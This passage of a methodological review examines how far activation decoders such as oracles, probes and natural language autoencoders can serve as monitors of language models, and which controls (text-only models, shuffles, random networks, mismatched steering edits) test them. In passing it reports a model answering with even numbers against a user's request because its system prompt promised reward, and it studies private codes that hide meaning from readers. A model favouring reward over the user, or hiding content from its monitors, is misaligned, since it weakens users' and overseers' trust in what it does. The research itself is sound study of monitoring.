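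That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activations, because the oracle had been trained to answer questions like these and the text-only Qwen3-8B had not. A fairer control would be a copy of the model trained on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and it performed similarly to the oracle. They don't regard the result as strong evidence, but the case for using oracles as monitors depends on this comparison more than on any other.

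### Word vectors and untrained networks

A probe's score can also come from information in the input text. Probes take numbers as input, so the control needs a simple numerical representation of the text. *World Properties without World Models* uses static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. A name is represented by the average of its words' vectors, without a network processing it in context.

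The study tests a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark, who decoded the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from language-model activations. It also tries vectors learned for each Wikipedia article, so that people or places with the same name have different vectors. The table compares the representations on the items that have an article vector. $R^2$ is the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

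| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median location error | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Ordinary word vectors explain about half the variance, and the article vectors match Pythia on location and nearly match Llama on year of death. A probe can score very well on location from coarse information alone, since predicting the average location of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 on the full set of places. When the study held out whole continents, every representation did worse than predicting the mean.

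The median errors fit the word-based explanation less well. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Squared error gives most weight to places that a probe puts on the wrong side of the world, so $R^2$ can stay low even when the probe is more accurate on the rest. Llama also orders places within countries better than the article vectors do, although its within-country correlation with latitude is only 0.36.

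The study concludes only that decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from information in fixed word associations. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because both they and the place names come from Wikipedia, and someone has already identified the right article. Their results show that word associations could produce much of the score, but not that Llama relies on those associations.

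Similar results hold for emotions. Averaged word vectors identified which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. The stories never named the emotion, but a story about grief can still contain related words such as "funeral".

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trains probes to detect, for example, whether a character in a scenario acted intentionally or had an obligation to prevent harm. These probes beat probes trained on shuffled labels in all five models. However, the study reports that they beat a text control based on weighted word counts across most layers in only the three largest models. Since word counts ignore word order, even in those three the probes might not beat a language model that read the scenario.

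A different control uses activations from an untrained network. Random weights scramble the input but keep much of its information, so a decoder may still recover which words the network received. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from trained Pythia models and from copies with random weights. They had a language model describe when each autoencoder feature was active, then scored how well each description predicted the feature's activity on other examples.

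For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word was given a new random vector instead of its usual embedding. A consistent vector for each word was therefore enough for good scores, even without a trained network.

The entries differed more than their scores. Those in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that the trained networks' entries are meaningless. Their result means that a good average score isn't enough to show that the entries reflect something the network learned.

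For a text decoder, the random-network control requires training a new decoder on the random network's activations. The original decoder would probably fail on them because they are unfamiliar, which would make the control too easy to beat. If the new decoder scores about as well as the original, the network's training contributed little to the original's score. If the new decoder scores lower, the network's training made the content easier to decode, though that content may still be only the input text.

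### When recovering the input text is enough

Bauer and colleagues argue that text inversion isn't always a failure. They think oracles would remain useful for interpretability even if a text-only model matched them on every task, because learning that a specific activation contains some piece of information would still be interesting, and oracles could help audit different models. But they concede that oracles would then be no more useful than the text for monitoring.

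The objection is correct for claims about what an activation contains. Suppose a document names a person at the start, and an NLA mentions that person when describing an activation 500 tokens later. A model with the full text could also name the person, but that doesn't show whether the activation still carries the name. A shuffle among similar documents tests this, provided the decoder receives no other clue. Likewise, if a company wants to know whether its stored activations expose users' prompts, successful inversion is the relevant result.

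Claiming that the decoder is a better monitor than someone reading the text requires stronger evidence. The decoder has to outperform a text-only model with comparable training on questions that the text doesn't settle.

Claims about what the model has inferred or believes are even harder to support, because the decoder could make the same inference from the text. Tests with secret words come closer to supporting them, since the target model learns its word in fine-tuning and the decoder has no other record of it. But the models' outputs contain hints from which a good reader might guess the word, so the text-only score still matters.

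A stronger design keeps the text the same and changes the model. We could train two copies of a model on different facts about the same people, give both the same sentence, and decode both activations. Swapping the targets between the copies is then a within-group shuffle in which the paired examples have identical input text. A decoder that relies only on the text and its own knowledge gives the same answer for both copies, so its margins on the two copies cancel and average to zero.

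Li and colleagues made part of this comparison with their invented people. They decoded activations from the model that had learned the reassigned attributes, and compared the answers with both the original and the reassigned attributes. The answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better, as we would expect if the decoder recovered the name and inferred the attributes from it.

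## Whether the decoded text is true and whether the model uses it

A positive reconstruction margin shows that a text carries information about its activation, but the sentences can still be false. Suppose we take a working NLA and swap the words in its descriptions according to a fixed, reversible list, so that "chemistry" becomes "poetry", "poetry" becomes "law", and so on. If $g$ is the swap and $z$ a description, a new reconstructor can undo the swap first:

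$$\mathrm{AR}'(g(z)) = \mathrm{AR}(z).$$

The reconstructed vectors, the FVE, the shuffle margin and the win rate all stay the same, even though a passage about chemistry now has a description about poetry.

Real NLAs start from English summaries instead of an arbitrary code, so the truth of the final text may depend on the truth of those summaries.

### False explanations that reconstruct well

The first section described researchers who added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary. During reinforcement learning, that sentence disappeared from all descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. A sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information, and descriptions can't exceed 150 tokens, so dropping it makes room for more useful words. The researchers also had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the summaries, which was harder to separate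 from the rest. Even then, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 200 iterations.

Falsehoods that vary with the activation are much harder to remove. In a third experiment on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers asked Claude to make every statement in the starting summaries false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in an advertisement about Latin American textile art came from Portuguese fishing villages. Once training was finished, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against the text it described.

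| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | Final FVE | Correct claims before | Correct claims at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have almost equal final FVEs, although one makes about eleven times as many correct claims as the other. FVE is an equally poor guide to accuracy across models. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE, 0.61, but 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details were correct.

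Part of the explanation is that the last paragraph of an NLA description usually quotes the end of the source text, and Claude almost always quoted it correctly even when told to write only falsehoods. Another NLA, trained on only the last paragraph of each starting summary, reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA, so the other paragraphs add little to the reconstruction. The false details may also help the reconstruction if they vary consistently with the topic, as in the word swap above.

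*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. By the formula for stricter baselines, this NLA explained about 44% of the variance that the quoted tokens left unexplained, since $1 - 0.20/0.36 \approx 0.44$. The 12-position NLA's descriptions contained 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Recent text is therefore a useful baseline for any claim that an NLA describes more than that text.

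### Private codes

Dingeto looked for codes in a setting where the truth was known exactly. The texts came from templates with slots for details such as objects and places, and a small NLA described the activations of a model that read them. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it to a false alternative makes the reconstruction worse. In all five runs of standard training, the NLA developed wording that was grounded but false. For the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points.

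Dingeto then scored the same descriptions with a second reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. This swap is a useful control because a private code works only for the verbalizer and reconstructor that learned it. On the slots with codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop doesn't simply mean that the second reconstructor was worse.

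Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by changing the wording of their NLAs' descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But these changes don't test whether a description is true, because they preserve its claims, and they would also preserve our swap of "chemistry" for "poetry".

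### Checking one claim at a time

If the reconstructor responds to a particular claim, removing that claim should increase the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one by one and found that, on average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

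Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing them instead of deleting them. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the corrected cosine by more than a threshold. The share of grounded claims was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% with 0.05 and 1.6% with 0.10, although the full descriptions scored 0.84. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words. The general subject of a description seems to account for most of its score.

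These percentages are lower bounds because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit detected specific claims at the same rate, the 2.1% would become about 7.5%, still a small minority. The audit can also miss a grounded claim when the text repeats it, because changing "dog" in one sentence may have little effect when another sentence still mentions a dog.

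A claim can also be true without being grounded. The verbalizer may generate a correct detail from the topic alone, and the reconstructor may not use it. Dingeto found that probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering general subject matter, so many of the details may not have been in the activation.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the deletion test covers only claims about the input text. They imagine a two-part description, that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation, so the second part, about what the state does, could be false without lowering the score.

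They think words score well when they lead the reconstructor to the right region of activation space, as true words often do. They add that if false claims made reconstruction worse, training should make them rarer, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. The argument means that the score can't confirm an account of what a state does, but it doesn't show that such accounts are usually false, since a correct one may also help to identify the activation.

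### More informative but no more truthful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs throughout training on five tasks with known answers. Performance improved with FVE for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On text classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results can therefore be used to compare stages of training, but they don't show that NLAs reveal more than the text does.

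A decoded text can become more informative while its false claims stay just as common, because a reader may get the right answer from a few good clues. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured informativeness and accuracy separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One judge answered questions using only the decoded text. Another compared each claim in it with the source text and marked the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

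On released NLAs for four open models, the first judge picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, but the second judge found that 76% to 93% of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three models and tracked an index that combined such assertions with writing defects. The index rose with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, and Lek and colleagues leave that question open. The rise differs from the flat rate in Anthropic's NLAs, perhaps because the models, judges and definitions differ.

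To test for specific content, Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of similar texts from 12 classification datasets, each with a question whose answer differs between the two texts. For example, the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice for "Alice lent Bob a book" and Bob for "Bob lent Alice a book." The judge answered once with the correct description and once with the description of the other text, known as a hard negative. This is a within-group shuffle with very closely matched partners.

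The score, called hard-negative separation, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the judge assigned to the right answer in the two cases. It rose from 0.6–1.1 nats (units of natural logarithm) to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. The descriptions therefore gained specific content even as the share of unsupported claims grew.

Lek and colleagues split this score into the benefit of the correct description over no description and the harm done by the wrong one. The benefit rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats, and the harm from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. The harm is larger partly because of how the score works. Without a description, the judge gives each of the two answers a probability of one half. Suppose a description raises the probability of its own text's answer to $p$. When the judge uses it for the other text, the right answer gets only $1-p$. The two parts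 are then

$$\text{benefit} = \log 2p, \qquad \text{harm} = -\log 2(1-p).$$

The harm exceeds the benefit for every $p$ except 0.5. At $p = 0.9$, the benefit is 0.59 and the harm is 1.61. The benefit better measures how much a reader gains from the text, just as the margin over a constant is stricter than the shuffle margin. In these experiments, the benefit corresponds to a rise in the typical probability (geometric mean) of the right answer from 60–67% to 68–82%.

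Some information in a description also doesn't increase the reconstruction reward. In an example by Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "horizontal" rules out north and south, but east and west still average to zero, so the best reconstruction is no closer on average than it would be without the description. A text can therefore be informative even if its reconstruction is no better than the mean.

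The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In the north–south–east–west example, "horizontal" now helps because it excludes two directions that the noisy copy leaves possible. The table compares the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions under each method.

| Model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
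|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Classification accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for each model. Most assertions still lacked support, which is unsurprising because the new reward also doesn't depend on whether the source supports them.

Longer training can also make an NLA less useful for some questions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every evaluation improved in the first 100 iterations. After that, the descriptions got worse at indicating when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. For most of training, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts.

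The study reduced false claims by using a judge for the last 50 iterations of training to reward claims that matched the source text or its likely continuations and penalise false ones. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was lower sensitivity to injected concepts. Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the standard NLA's description included made-up details such as a student organisation at UC Berkeley, while the supervised one's described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Vague descriptions can score well on accuracy, so an accuracy score needs a measure of specificity beside it. A generic description is a useful baseline for the same reason.

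### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

Even a true and specific description may contain information that has no effect on the model's output. A network's early activations preserve much of its input, so a probe might recover the number of commas in a sentence even if no later layer uses that number.

The same problem arises in neuroscience. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticise what they call the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from brain activity, we have strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They argue that a classifier can extract information from the recording that the brain doesn't use. Linking the decoded information to behaviour makes the inference stronger but isn't proof, because the two may have a common cause.

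An intervention can test more directly whether the model uses the decoded content. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's internal state with a state from another input and see how the output changes. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no role in the answer, replacing it should not have had this effect.

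Dingeto's work shows that content can be perfectly decodable from a layer that has almost no influence on the model's behaviour. Dingeto trained models with extra outputs that forced one layer to keep chosen content decodable. In the template texts, new probes recovered that content perfectly, but patching the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, with an effect of about 0.003. A small effect at one layer doesn't prove that the model never uses the content, because copies at other layers or tokens may be enough.

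We can also test whether a description helps predict how the model would behave under different conditions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times and then a wrong one. It removed the last square to find out which wrong answers that square had caused. A judge then tried to identify those cases from the NLA's description of the last square.

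Performance on this task did not improve after the first 100 iterations. The study suggests that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. It also cites an experiment in which several activation-based tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

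An NLA offers a convenient way to carry out interventions, because researchers can edit the text and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. If $z$ is the original description and $z'$ the edited one, then

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Taking the difference cancels any constant error in the reconstructions.

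Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then added the resulting vector at the line break. When they added it with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

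A random disturbance would rarely produce "mouse" in a poem about a carrot, so the vector must carry something specific to the edit. That doesn't prove the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a vector for "mouse" might promote the word even if the model had no plan. Adding the same vector at other tokens, or in poems without a rabbit, would help distinguish these explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this concern with an edit that didn't name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. The resulting vector made odd answers more common and was more effective than a random vector.

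The random control is needed because any disturbance that breaks the preference for even numbers will produce some odd ones. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers could respond to the edit in the same way.

A random vector may also be too weak a control. The maths experiment in the section on win rates used 65 problems where the NLA's description pointed to a possible mistake or an irrelevant idea. One problem was to find the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. Gemma answered 561, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited the description to mention powers of two and steered Gemma with the difference, it gave the correct answer, 6.

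Vectors from other problems also corrected this answer about 17% of the time, which weakens the evidence that the description had identified the cause of the error. Across all 65 problems, a problem's own vector corrected 11 answers, and the vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Apparently, a disturbance near the end of the computation is often enough to move Gemma to the right answer.

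The correct edit succeeded 11 times out of 65 and mismatched edits succeeded 10 times, so these successes are no evidence for the descriptions. But the comparison is too small to rule out a modest advantage for the correct edit. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a true advantage of ten points is possible.

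Causal tests need mismatched controls as much as decoding tests do. Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit measures the effect of a general disturbance. Applying the edit from a different problem is a stricter control, because that edit also comes from the reconstructor and resembles a real change in activations. Making an irrelevant edit to the same description tests whether the content of the edit matters. For patching, we can rotate the activation by the same angle towards a random direction and keep its length unchanged, so that the control moves the activation as far as the patch does.

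The researcher should predict the new answer before steering and count only that answer as a success, because a vector can also change the answer just by disrupting the model. The researcher should also try the same steering strengths for the controls as for the real edit and select among them in the same way, because trying ten strengths and keeping the best raises the success rate of a mismatched vector too.
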